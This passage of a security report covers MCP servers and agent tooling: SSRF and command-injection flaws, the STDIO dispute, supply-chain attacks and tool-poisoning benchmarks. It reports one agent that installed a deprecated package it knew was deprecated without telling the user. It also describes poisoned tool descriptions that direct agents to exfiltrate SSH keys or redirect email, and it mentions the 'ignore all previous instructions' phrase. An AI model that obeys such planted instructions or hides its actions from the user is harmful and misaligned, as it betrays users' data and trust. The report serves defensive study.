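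The evidence for the other four cases is Mohiuddin's own account. He says JPMorgan's documentation server had two tools for fetching pages, one that checked the domain against a list and one that fetched any address. According to him, the flaw was of medium severity, and JPMorgan's security team confirmed and fixed it. He also says that Weaviate restricted one module to Google's own addresses, and that DINUM's server for the French open-data platform had fetched addresses supplied from outside. Five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings, he says.

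Five unrelated teams had the same flaw, which is good evidence that developers easily make this mistake. The list doesn't reliably show how often they make it, because Mohiuddin chose which servers to examine and didn't list the sound ones. He says JPMorgan copied its server from an Amazon project that never fetched a caller's address, so JPMorgan's changes introduced the flaw. That makes it look more like a common oversight than a consequence of the protocol.

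### The dispute over STDIO

The April 2026 dispute concerns commands that a program is supposed to run. To start a local server, a host reads a command and its arguments from its settings and passes them to the SDK, which runs them. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) shows that the chat application NextChat, for example, reads them from a settings file. OX Security, a software security company, called this arrangement a critical flaw in a report published on 15 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*.

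OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* states that the official SDKs run any command they receive, in every supported programming language. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run. OX estimates that the flaw affects over 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 instances.

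Anthropic called the behavior expected and declined to change the protocol. It told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Anthropic later changed its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters, and left developers responsible for securing the code.

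OX Security has evidence that developers get this wrong, because its researchers ran commands on six live platforms with real users. OX says the web page of Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections, but its backend also accepted STDIO. The researchers changed a connection test to use STDIO and ran a command on Letta's production machines. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, let any visitor obtain a session token and set a command, and OX found over 915 copies of it on the public internet. OX argues that nobody can expect tens of thousands of developers to each discover this danger on their own. It asked for SDKs to accept only commands the developer has set in advance, or at least to make developers turn on a setting clearly labelled unsafe before allowing others.

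The case for Anthropic's position is that STDIO is meant to start programs. A server can be any program, so an SDK has no general way to tell a good command from a bad one. Most programming languages have a function that starts programs, and if an application passes untrusted text to it, programmers usually blame the application. flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* collects similar answers from LangChain and FastMCP, whose libraries build on the same mechanism. LangChain said that the application's author must check input from untrusted sources, and FastMCP said that STDIO starts a process by design.

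Anthropic's answer about permission applies to a programmer who edits the settings on his own computer, since he can already run any command there. It does not apply to LangFlow, where a stranger sets the command that runs on someone else's machine. A deployment's exposure therefore depends on who can change the command.

| Deployment | Who can set the command | Exposure to this problem |
|---|---|---|
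| Application with commands fixed in its code | Its developer | None, unless someone can alter the code |
| Desktop application whose settings only the user edits | The user | Little, though the user may be tricked into adding a harmful server |
| Coding tool whose agent can edit the settings | The agent, and so anyone who steers it | High if changes take effect without informed approval |
| Web platform where users configure their own servers | Any account holder, or anyone if there is no login | High, because outsiders run commands on the platform's machine |

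Coding tools are the hardest to judge. In OX's demonstration against the coding tool Windsurf, the victim visits an attacker's website and copies a prompt from it. The site then sends Windsurf a hidden instruction, Windsurf changes its settings without showing the user how, and the new command runs immediately. OX describes this as needing no user interaction, although the victim has to visit the site and paste the prompt first. OX also lists Cursor and Claude Code as vulnerable, but says attacks on them require some user action. Cursor's makers replied that the user has to accept the edit. How well that protects users depends on whether they can see and understand the command.

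The figure of 200,000 is an upper limit and much too high as an estimate of machines a stranger could take over, because deployments with fixed commands use the same SDK but are safe from this attack. The count of 915 LangFlow copies is firmer, though OX did not claim to have tested each one. OX's table of confirmed flaws has ten entries, two of which share a CVE number, and only three are marked as patched.

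The SDKs do what their designers intended, as Anthropic says, but OX is right that the design is easy to misuse. A warning in the code would have taken little effort to add. OX's proposed list of allowed commands would not be enough by itself. The agent-building tool Flowise already had such a list, and OX got around it by giving a permitted program an argument that made it run another command.

### Ordinary mistakes in the kits

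SDKs also contain plain bugs that their makers do not defend. On 20 October 2026, the maintainers of the official TypeScript SDK published five security advisories, which KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) summarizes. The flaws affect programs that communicate over HTTP, but not servers that use only STDIO. One of the more serious flaws, in versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the server package, can deliver one client's replies to another. In September, The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported a login flaw in the official Python SDK.

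Kits for building AI applications in general can have the same flaws as servers. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) describes an SSRF flaw in version 1.0.0 of the AI kit for Laravel, a framework for building websites. Two of the kit's components accepted a file's web address from the client and fetched the file without checking the address. The flaw had no CVE number when Laravel announced the fix, so a company that looks for outdated packages by CVE number might have missed it.

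For three of the five TypeScript flaws, developers must change their own code or settings as well as install the new version. This weakens OX's claim that one change to the official SDKs would instantly protect every project that uses them.

### How common are these flaws?

Published estimates of the share of servers with security flaws range from under one percent to about half, mainly because researchers count different things. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo et al., 2025) used the loosest method, searching code for functions that could be dangerous. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) used Semgrep, a program that applies rules to source code, to find parameters that flow into such functions. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of servers in the official registry for suspicious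 text patterns, then checked a sample by hand. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested running servers on the internet instead of examining code. Kraishan also cites a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues that combined several kinds of code analysis.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues, 2025 | 1,899 open-source servers | Code analysis | 7.2% had general vulnerabilities |
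| Guo and colleagues, September 2025 | 8,401 projects from six marketplaces | Search for sensitive functions | 4,095 servers call at least one, and about 1,410 refer to system commands |
| Li and Gao, October 2025 | 67,057 entries in six registries | Semgrep rules | 833 vulnerable servers |
| Sun and colleagues, May 2026 | 39,884 server repositories | Tracing of parameters, then attacks through an agent running GPT-5.4 | 106 previously unknown flaws |
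| *Exposed by Design*, July 2026 | 414 internet-facing servers | Tests on running servers | 68 reportable flaws |
| Kraishan, August 2026 | 14,353 servers in the official registry | 31 text patterns, for eight kinds of weakness | Command injection in 1.06%, SSRF in 1.33% |

The 4,095 servers do not necessarily have flaws. A server that fetches web pages has to call a function to do so, and the call is dangerous only if an attacker can misuse it.

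Kraishan's hand check shows how much the estimated rates depend on the method. Only 7 of 42 alerts for command injection were real, because matching a text pattern does not show whether outside input ever reaches the shell. The corrected rate is 0.18 percent, or about 25 servers. For SSRF, 30 of 42 alerts were real, which gives a corrected rate of 0.95 percent, or about 136 servers. The correction removes false alarms but does not add flaws the scanner missed, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. One person did all the labelling, and a third of the registry's servers had no code to scan. The scan also had no category for SQL injection or path traversal.

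Li and Gao had far fewer false alarms. They inspected 41 of the 377 servers their tool had flagged on MCP.so and found that only four had been flagged wrongly. Their rules traced parameters into dangerous functions, which probably explains much of the difference, though the two studies also covered different servers.

Sun and colleagues applied the strictest standard, counting a flaw only if an agent triggered it with a visible effect. They found 106 flaws, or fewer than three per thousand repositories. This rate is a minimum because they looked only for new flaws and did not cover SQL injection. CVE numbers for 67 of the flaws provide some outside confirmation.

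They also compared three detectors on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 without. Their own detector raised no false alarms and missed 10 of the flawed servers (7.7 percent). MCPSafetyScanner, which probes running servers, wrongly flagged 43.1 percent of the clean servers and missed 63.8 percent of the flawed ones. Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 24.6 percent and missed 73.1 percent, largely because it judges a server's tools by their descriptions and many of these flaws are in the code. The comparison favors their detector, because it had discovered 67 of the flawed servers. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16 percent.

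False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. At the rates above, if 100 of 10,000 servers were flawed, Cisco's scanner would correctly flag about 27 of them and wrongly flag about 2,400 others, so only about one alert in 90 would be real. A raw count from such a tool is weak evidence of how many servers are vulnerable.

The live tests found the most flaws for their sample size, 68 in 414 servers, including SQL injection, path traversal, and SSRF aimed at cloud metadata services. One server may have several flaws, so the share of vulnerable servers may be below 16 percent. But strangers could reach these servers, whereas many in the code scans are obscure projects. Half the servers in Kraishan's census have at most one GitHub star, a user's mark of approval.

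Counts of published flaws also depend on judgement. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) searched the US vulnerability database for "MCP" in February 2026 and judged 35 of 116 results to be about open-source MCP servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 records and kept only 24, although it also included clients and SDKs. Most of the 24 involve command injection, path traversal or remote code execution, and most are of high or critical severity. Such a list overrepresents the kinds of flaw that researchers look for and report.

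Where researchers checked their alerts, they found command injection and SSRF each in about 1 percent of servers or less. That is still well over a hundred servers in the official registry, and Akamai's cases show that official servers for major databases can be vulnerable too.

### Controls that match the flaws

Parameterized queries are the standard control against SQL injection. The developer writes the query with placeholders and sends the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as SQL. Placeholders work for values such as a customer's name, but generally not for table or database names. The unchecked parameter in the Doris server was a database name, so the developer needs to check it against a list of permitted names. A tool meant to run any query, like the one for Pinot, needs a login and a database account that can read only the tables it should.

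To prevent command injection, a server can start a program directly and pass each argument separately, without a shell that would interpret punctuation. If users may choose what to run, the developer should offer a fixed list of commands that includes their arguments, as the Flowise bypass and the Git server's argument injection show. To prevent path traversal, the server should work out where a path leads, following any links, and then check that the destination is inside the permitted folder.

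SSRF is harder to prevent because a web address can lead to a different machine by the time the server sends its request. In an attack called DNS rebinding, an attacker who controls a domain name gives the server a harmless IP address for the check and an internal one moments later. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the server check the IP address when it connects, refuse internal addresses, and repeat the check for every redirect. Mohiuddin, under the name Syed, submitted this draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The draft has no official standing, but Google's fix includes a guard against the same attack.

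Such checks can also contain mistakes. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) describes an SSRF flaw, published in December 2026, in two mcp-fetch-server functions that, judging by their names, validate URLs and the IP addresses behind them. The flaw affects versions from 1.1.0 up to the fix in 1.2.0 and has a severity score of 9.2, with no known exploitation. Syed's draft also recommends restricting a server's connections through the operating system or container, so that a mistake in the code does not expose the internal network.

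All these checks have to run in the server or the system around it. A developer can also write warnings into a tool's description so that the model avoids dangerous values, but an attacker who calls the server directly can ignore the description.

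## How do malicious packages and look-alike servers get installed?

Careful coding does not protect users who install the wrong server or a tampered copy of the right one. The software company's email server goes through several steps before it reaches the programmers, and an attacker can enter at each one. Its developer keeps the source code in a repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. A build script combines this code with packages by other authors and uploads the result to npm. The developer then lists the server in a registry, where the programmers find it. They copy a few lines from its page into their coding application's settings, and the application downloads the package and starts it.

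| Step | How an attacker enters | Type of attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Writes a harmful server, or adds harmful code to an honest one with a stolen login | Malicious developer or account hijacker |
| Imported packages | Publishes one under a misspelled name, or takes over a genuine one | Malicious developer or account hijacker |
| Build and upload | Changes the build script, or uploads a package that differs from the source | Account hijacker |
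| Registry | Lists a look-alike, or takes over the address behind an old listing | Malicious developer or account hijacker |
| Installation | Offers a fake installer, or registers a name that people and agents use by mistake | Malicious developer |
| Settings file | Uses malware already on the machine to add a server that nobody chose | Malicious developer |

### Names that people and agents get wrong

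An npm package name can begin with a scope, such as `@modelcontextprotocol/`, and only the scope's owner can publish under it. A name without a scope goes to whoever registers it first. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, describes `mcp-server-github`, an npm package that received installations meant for the official `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. Other entries from June 2026 describe the same trick with `mcp-server-fetch` (OSV's *MAL-2026-5476*) and `mcp-server-figma` (OSV's *MAL-2026-5477*). OffSeq (2026) lists another such package, `mcp-server-sequential-thinking`.

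The fake GitHub package sent the computer's name and current folder to an outside address each time it was installed. A fake Supabase server sent similar details to an address containing "canary log", according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5485*, so its publisher may have been a researcher counting mistaken installations. But npm runs installation scripts automatically, and the fake server's script could just as easily have stolen passwords.

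An agent, like a person, can mistake a look-alike server for the genuine one. In Hou and colleagues' demonstration of a look-alike server stealing an access token, the host was connected to a genuine server called `github-mcp` and a malicious one called `mcp-github`. The genuine server was described as the official one, and the malicious server as fast and easy to integrate. When the user asked the agent to commit code changes, it picked `mcp-github`. The agent could judge the servers only by their names and descriptions, which the host did not verify. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. Both servers were also already connected, so somebody must have installed the fake one first.

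Agents increasingly install packages and servers themselves. Glow Labs, the research group of a security company, read transcripts of real coding sessions in which agents had installed or suggested deprecated MCP servers, which their developers no longer maintain. In 98 percent of these sessions, the agent appears to have recalled the package name from its model's training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). In the rest, the user had asked for the old package by name. The researchers looked only at sessions with deprecated servers, so the figure does not show how often agents choose one.

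Looking up the package first did not always help. In one session, the agent checked npm, saw a notice that the package was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. The deprecated packages in the study had over 17.3 million downloads from July 2025. They are abandoned, not malicious, though Glow Labs found four serious flaws in them that nobody plans to fix. Agents' habit of recalling package names also helps people who publish look-alikes, because an attacker who can predict the name can register it.

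### Listings that lead to someone else's code

A registry can also send users to the wrong server under the right name. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined this risk using 67,057 entries collected from six registries in late June and early July 2025. Two of the registries, npm and Smithery, store the servers' files. The other four (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) mainly provide links, and 99 percent of their 52,539 entries pointed to GitHub repositories.

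Such a link contains the name of a GitHub account. If a developer deletes the account, GitHub makes the name available again after 90 days. An attacker can then register the name and recreate the missing repository, and the registry's old link will lead to the attacker's code. Li and Gao found 1,379 broken links, and in 212 of them the account name was available to register.

Renamed accounts create a similar risk that is harder to notice because the link still works. GitHub redirects visitors from the old account name to the new one, but anyone may claim the old name. If someone claims it and creates a repository with the same name as the server's, the redirect stops and visitors get that person's repository instead. Li and Gao found 304 such links. In 139 cases, someone had also listed the server under the developer's new account name, so users might see two entries and pick the one open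 to hijacking.

These add up to 516 entries open to hijacking, about 1 percent of the four registries' listings. The number of distinct servers is probably lower, because the same repository may appear in several registries. Of these entries, mcp.so had 209, MCP Store 160, MCP Market 145 and Pulse MCP only two. All are potential hijackings, since Li and Gao did not register any of the names.

Some developers exposed their repositories more directly, by publishing their GitHub tokens on the site mcp.so. The site lets developers post an example of the settings a user needs, and its template has a space for a GitHub token. Some misunderstood the template and entered their own. Among 5,659 examples, Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. A token with write access would let a stranger change the server's source code, but the test showed only that the tokens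 were valid, not that they had write access. Li and Gao told mcp.so and received no reply, but when they repeated the search they found only one token, which had expired.

They also found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in a prefix or suffix, such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In about 81 percent of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of these developers may well be honest, since several people can write a server for the same service. But a user cannot tell from the names which package comes from the service's own company.

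A model can choose the right tool and still have the call go to the wrong server. Li and Gao connected two servers to the coding application Cursor, both offering a tool called `send_email`. Cursor added each server's name to its tool so that the model could tell them apart, but it ignored the name when making the call and always ran the tool from whichever server came first in the settings file. Cursor's makers confirmed the behavior but classified it as a functional issue, not a security flaw.

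The study found many weaknesses that attackers could exploit, but little sign that they were doing so. Its scan for hidden instructions flagged 18 servers, most of them demonstrations written for teaching or research. But the registries did little checking. About one in six of the MCP.so entries that Hou and colleagues sampled was not a usable server, and they found no formal security or identity checks on the site. The directory mcp-get did verify and sign servers, but it listed only 59.

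### Fake reputations and false installers

By 2026, criminals were using look-alike servers to spread ordinary malware. In February, the security firm Straiker described a copy of a genuine server that gives agents access to health data from the Oura Ring. The attackers created GitHub accounts that copied one another's projects, so that each account looked established. They then published an infected version in a separate repository, left out the original author and submitted the server to public registries, as Security Affairs' *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware* explains. The malware, StealC, steals credentials, browser passwords and data from cryptocurrency wallets, according to The Hacker News (2026). Straiker says that this exposed thousands of people, though not all of them were necessarily infected.

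The Oura server was part of a much larger operation. The security company Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, of which more than 800 posed as MCP servers or as skills, which are packages that give an agent a new ability. These fake servers and skills appeared over 600 times in public AI registries and catalogs, and the wave peaked in April 2026. Island calls it "AgentBaiting" when an agent looks for a new capability and finds one of these repositories. Island counted over 14 million downloads across the whole operation, but most of the repositories had nothing to do with agent tools, and a download does not necessarily mean that a machine was infected.

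Attackers can also bypass the registries and publish fake servers directly on GitHub. In November 2026, the security firm Apiiro reported two that claimed to check users' reward points at the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes how the attackers manipulated GitHub's search. One of their repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might make. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to have been created in batches. A bot had made nearly all of the code changes, so the projects seemed active.

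A user had to download one of these servers and add it to an agent's settings. The malware then ran as soon as the agent started the server, before any tool call, so a prompt to approve tool calls could not stop it. On Windows, when the user copied a cryptocurrency address, the malware replaced it with one of the attackers' own. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900, but Apiiro could not say how much came from victims and published no victim count. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports 36 live repositories.

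Installer spoofing targets users who already know which server they want but need help setting it up. In September 2025, Hou and colleagues listed five unofficial installers for MCP servers. The one with the most GitHub stars, mcp-installer, lets users ask for a server in plain language. Installers are convenient because every server needs its own settings, but users seldom read the code they run with one click. Hou and colleagues warned of tampered installers but documented no attack on any of the five.

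Real cases have since involved OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant that users run themselves. In March 2026, researchers at the software company JFrog found a fake OpenClaw installer on npm that stole passwords, browser cookies and keys. It had about 178 downloads, according to Digital Watch's *Malicious npm package targets developers with Openclaw impersonation*. Another fake appeared on GitHub under a convincing organization name and became a top result in Bing's AI search, so an AI tool helped the attacker before the victim had installed any agent. GitHub removed the repositories after the security firm Huntress reported them, but Huntress found three more accounts continuing the campaign, according to a summary on daily.dev.

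### Backdoors and poisoned dependencies

A malicious server is most useful to its developer if it also does its job. Hou and colleagues demonstrated this with a file-reading server that returned the requested file correctly. If the file path contained a certain marker, the server also ran the command that followed the marker. This is a backdoor, a hidden way in that a user testing the server with normal file names would not have noticed. Anyone who could influence the path the agent supplied could use the backdoor.

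Harmful code can also be in the packages a server imports. A small server may import dozens of packages, which import others, and its developer has probably read few of them. In February 2026, Socket, a company that monitors package stores, reported at least 19 malicious npm packages in a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE. One was `suport-color`, a misspelling of the widely used `supports-color`, and another was `claud-code`. They worked like the packages they imitated while stealing passwords and keys, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026).

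The malware could also spread through honest developers. If it found a login for npm or GitHub on an infected machine, it added a malicious package to the victim's projects and published the altered projects from the victim's account. A developer who mistyped one dependency could therefore infect every user of their server. On developers' machines, this stage began only after 48 to 96 hours, so a short test of the package would have missed it.

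SANDWORM_MODE also added a rogue MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other coding applications, without users looking for it in a registry or choosing to install it. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) says the server offered three harmless-looking tools with hidden instructions to collect keys. After Socket's warning, npm removed the packages, GitHub took down related repositories, and the network company Cloudflare disabled some of the attackers' infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*.

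Account hijackers can reach many users more simply by publishing under a name people already trust. In September 2026, someone released malicious versions of MemOS, a memory system for agents, on both npm and PyPI. Zanki (2026) reported in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that the packages installed programs that steal developers' secrets. The npm package was a plugin for OpenClaw. According to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, its malware ran when OpenClaw started and whenever the plugin recalled a memory, and the plugin exposed users' prompts to the attacker.

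Extensions for code editors give attackers a way into the host. In October 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared on Open VSX, the marketplace that Cursor and similar editors use. It added the attacker's key to the machine so the attacker could log in remotely, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. Many machines had remote login turned off, and a bug in the malware often kept it from turning remote login on in macOS. Cursor said that Anthropic had not developed the malicious version.

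In May 2026, attackers published a compromised version of the Nx Console extension that searched for Claude Code's settings as well as passwords and tokens. VentureBeat reports that the next day GitHub confirmed a breach in which attackers used a different poisoned extension to steal about 3,800 of its repositories.

| Attack | Time available | Known reach | Who found or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
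| Nx Console extension, 18 May 2026 | 11 minutes | People who opened a workspace in that time; over 2.2 million installations overall | The Nx team |
| Package for the dforge-mcp server, 9 September 2026 | About 36 minutes | No confirmed victims | CloudSEK, a security firm |
| MemOS packages, 23 September 2026 | Socket reported them the same day | A project with about 11,500 GitHub stars | Socket |
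| Claude Code extension, 29 October 2026 | About 11 hours | At most 5,000 Cursor users | Phorion, a security firm |
| Fake Lighter and Aster servers, reported 26 November 2026 | First payments to the operation in February | About $49,900 received, no victim count | Apiiro |

The hijacked releases lasted minutes or hours, while the operation behind the fake exchange servers took in money for about nine months. A genuine project has maintainers and users who may notice an unexpected release, but a look-alike has no honest owner who would report a problem. A company that updates automatically is therefore exposed mainly to hijackers, while a company that often tries new servers is exposed mainly to look-alikes.

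### Why a signed package can still be malicious

Shen and colleagues point out that MCP does not require a server to prove its identity cryptographically or to prove that nobody has altered its contents. Clients instead rely on the server's web address or its location on the user's machine.

The official MCP Registry checks publishers' accounts and domains, which stops some look-alikes. For example, a stranger cannot list a server under the domain of the email company Postmark. No such check stopped someone from publishing `postmark-mcp` on npm in 2025. Postmark told The Hacker News (2025) that the package was a fake that used Postmark's name to steal email data. But the registry's check would not stop the same person from listing a mail server under their own account or a stolen one.

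A digital signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since, so it protects against tampering on the way to the user. It doesn't protect against a malicious signer or someone who has stolen the key, because their signatures are also valid.

Provenance is a signed record of the repository, exact source code version and build process that produced a package. It can help expose a hijacker who uploads a package from elsewhere. The malicious MemOS releases on npm lacked the usual reference to a source code version, which was one reason Socket suspected an account takeover. npm can also require uploads to come from a particular build process, an arrangement called trusted publishing, so the developer no longer needs an upload password that someone might steal.

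The attack on the MCP server package `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp` got past both provenance and trusted publishing. The attacker could already change the main branch of the project's repository, possibly because malware had infected a maintainer's machine. The attacker altered three lines so that any change to that branch would start the release process, then fourteen minutes later rewrote the process to publish without anyone's approval. GitHub built and published the malicious version, 0.2.21, with a valid provenance record that named the attacker's change. The package would have passed npm's signature check, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. CloudSEK, which investigated, concluded that provenance attests where a package was built but doesn't establish that its source can be trusted.

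If a build is reproducible, anyone can compile the published source code and get the same file, byte for byte. A mismatch shows that the package contains something the source does not, for example because an attacker has taken over the build machine. Hou and colleagues recommend reproducible builds along with signatures and checksums, both for servers and for the packages they import. Reproducible builds would not have helped in the dforge-mcp case, because the malicious line was in the source code. A person comparing the two versions could have found that line in the 99-kilobyte file.

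## How can a rogue server steer an agent through tool descriptions?

A rogue server can do damage without harmful code, because the model reads its tool descriptions alongside those of every other server. Suppose the software company also installs an arithmetic server to add up invoices. Whoever controls that server can write descriptions that change how the agent uses the company's files and mailbox.

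| Attack | What it changes | Example at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Preference manipulation | Which tool the model chooses | The arithmetic server also offers a mail tool, praised as the most reliable one, and the agent picks it |
| Tool name conflict | Which tool a name refers to | The arithmetic server offers its own `send_email`, and the host runs it in place of the company's |
| Tool poisoning | Which actions the agent adds | The addition tool's description asks the agent to read a key file too |
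| Cross-server shadowing | How the agent uses another server's tool | The addition tool's description contains a rule about outgoing mail, and the company's own mail tool sends messages to the attacker |

Preference manipulation and name conflicts work only if the agent runs the attacker's tool, but poisoning and shadowing can work without that because the tool's description is already in the model's context.

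Researchers define these attacks differently. Hou and colleagues describe shadowing as the use of duplicate or overlapping names, but in their demonstration an addition tool's description contains a rule about a mail tool. In many experiments, researchers count both poisoning and shadowing as tool poisoning.

Their demonstration of preference manipulation is simpler. Three tools add two integers with identical code, but one tool's description calls it the best and most trusted. The agent chose that tool and cited the description when the user asked why. A developer might do this just to get more calls, for instance if they charge per call, or to obtain the data in each call.

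### The poisoned addition tool

In the survey's example of tool poisoning, a user asks the agent to add 5 and 1. The agent answers 6 and mentions carrying out some background steps that the tool required, and a user in a hurry would see nothing wrong.

The longer description that the model had read begins with a statement that the tool adds two integers. It then has a passage, marked as important, with instructions to open a file containing an SSH key (which programmers use to log in to other machines), send the contents to an outside address, and then return the sum.

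The addition tool itself cannot read or send the file, because its code only returns the sum of two numbers. The agent would read the file with a separate file tool and send it with a web tool, both of which run with the user's permissions. The agent is therefore a confused deputy, because it uses its user's permissions on behalf of a server that lacks them. Running the arithmetic server in a container with no access to files or the network would not help, because that server never accesses the file.

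A code scan finds nothing for the same reason. The function only performs an addition, so no value reaches a dangerous function. The instructions are in the function's description, which the computer never executes. To find them, a scanner has to interpret the description as natural language.

The agent in the demonstration failed to read the file. Reading it would have done little harm, because the file was a public key, which is safe to share.

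### Two benchmarks from 2025

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow poisoned tool descriptions. They built 1,348 test cases from 45 real servers with 353 tools. Each case paired a harmless request with a poisoned tool. They tested 16 models, four of them both with and without a reasoning mode, which made 20 settings. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instruction.

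On average, 36.5 percent of attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 5.1 percent for Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3 percent of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the instruction, not because it recognized a threat.

The most successful attacks, at 46.7 percent, changed a parameter in a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. This is shadowing in the terms used here. Attacks that made the agent take a different action succeeded in 36.7 percent of cases if the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and in 26.7 percent if the user asked for something related. (The paper's counts for these three groups add up to 1,497, not 1,348, so the size of each group is uncertain.)

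Wang and colleagues also found that an effective description states when to act, what to do and why it is necessary. Instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through tool results, contain only the action, and they almost never worked as tool descriptions. Stock phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, raised the average success rate by less than three percentage points. Attackers can therefore leave out the phrases that a simple filter would look for.

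In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and ran the tools. They combined 65 user tasks, 304 harmless tools and 405 attack tools into 2,000 attacks and tried them on ten models. They checked the workspace to see whether the attacker had achieved the goal, such as changing a file. Attacks that put instructions in a tool's description succeeded 20.2 percent of the time on average. The rate was 66.9 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet, 48.9 percent for GPT-5 and zero for Llama 3.3 70B.

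Look-alike names and preference manipulation through advertising were each tested only together with a second attack, in which the chosen tool returned a fake error message containing instructions. The combined attack succeeded 14.6 percent of the time with look-alike names and 30.4 percent with advertising. The look-alike tools had a suffix such as "_v1", so their names resembled the originals but did not truly conflict with them.

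These figures understate how often the agent chose the wrong tool, because the attack succeeded only if the agent also obeyed the fake error. GPT-5 rarely obeyed fake errors, so advertising combined with a fake error succeeded in only 1.3 percent of its cases. When the advertised tool only asked for information it did not need, such as the name of the language model, the attack succeeded in 86.3 percent of cases, so GPT-5 was evidently choosing the advertised tool most of the time.

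Other tests of older models show that the success rate depends heavily on the test. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o through the coding tool Cline succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of runs, whether they aimed to run commands, inject code or leak information. The agent also nearly always completed the user's own task, so the user had little reason to be suspicious. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) reports a 25.1 percent success rate for tool poisoning against the same model.

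### Tests on models from 2026

The best evidence on newer models comes from Shaikh and Montaruli's *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). From 22 to 24 July 2026, they tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios. They ran each model through 11 frameworks (libraries for building agents) and directly through OpenAI's programming interface, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

In each run, the researchers connected the agent to an honest server with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious one. They put a secret in a folder that the agent could read and set up a web server to stand in for the attacker's. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a harmful call, such as one containing the attacker's address, or if a request reached that web server. Attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of the 9,215 runs that gave a clear result, and the rate varied greatly between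 models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 129 of 530 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 of 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

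Refusals were once rare in every model, but Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its runs (42 percent) and cited the poisoned description. However, a model can identify the prompt injection and still make the harmful call, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in four of the ten successful attacks on it.

The choice of framework mattered much less. Nine of the 12 configurations had rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent. Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate check of tool descriptions in any framework's code. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6 percent, because the way it runs tools rarely let the outgoing call complete. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had the highest rate, 34.4 percent.

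The low rates for the newest Claude models are encouraging, but all 45 scenarios build on published techniques, and developers may have trained their models on similar ones. An attacker who can test descriptions against a particular model may do better. Shaikh and Montaruli cite an automated method, MCP-ITP, that reached 84.2 percent. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes another, ToolHijacker, which treats writing a tool's documentation as an optimization problem.

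### What counts as a success

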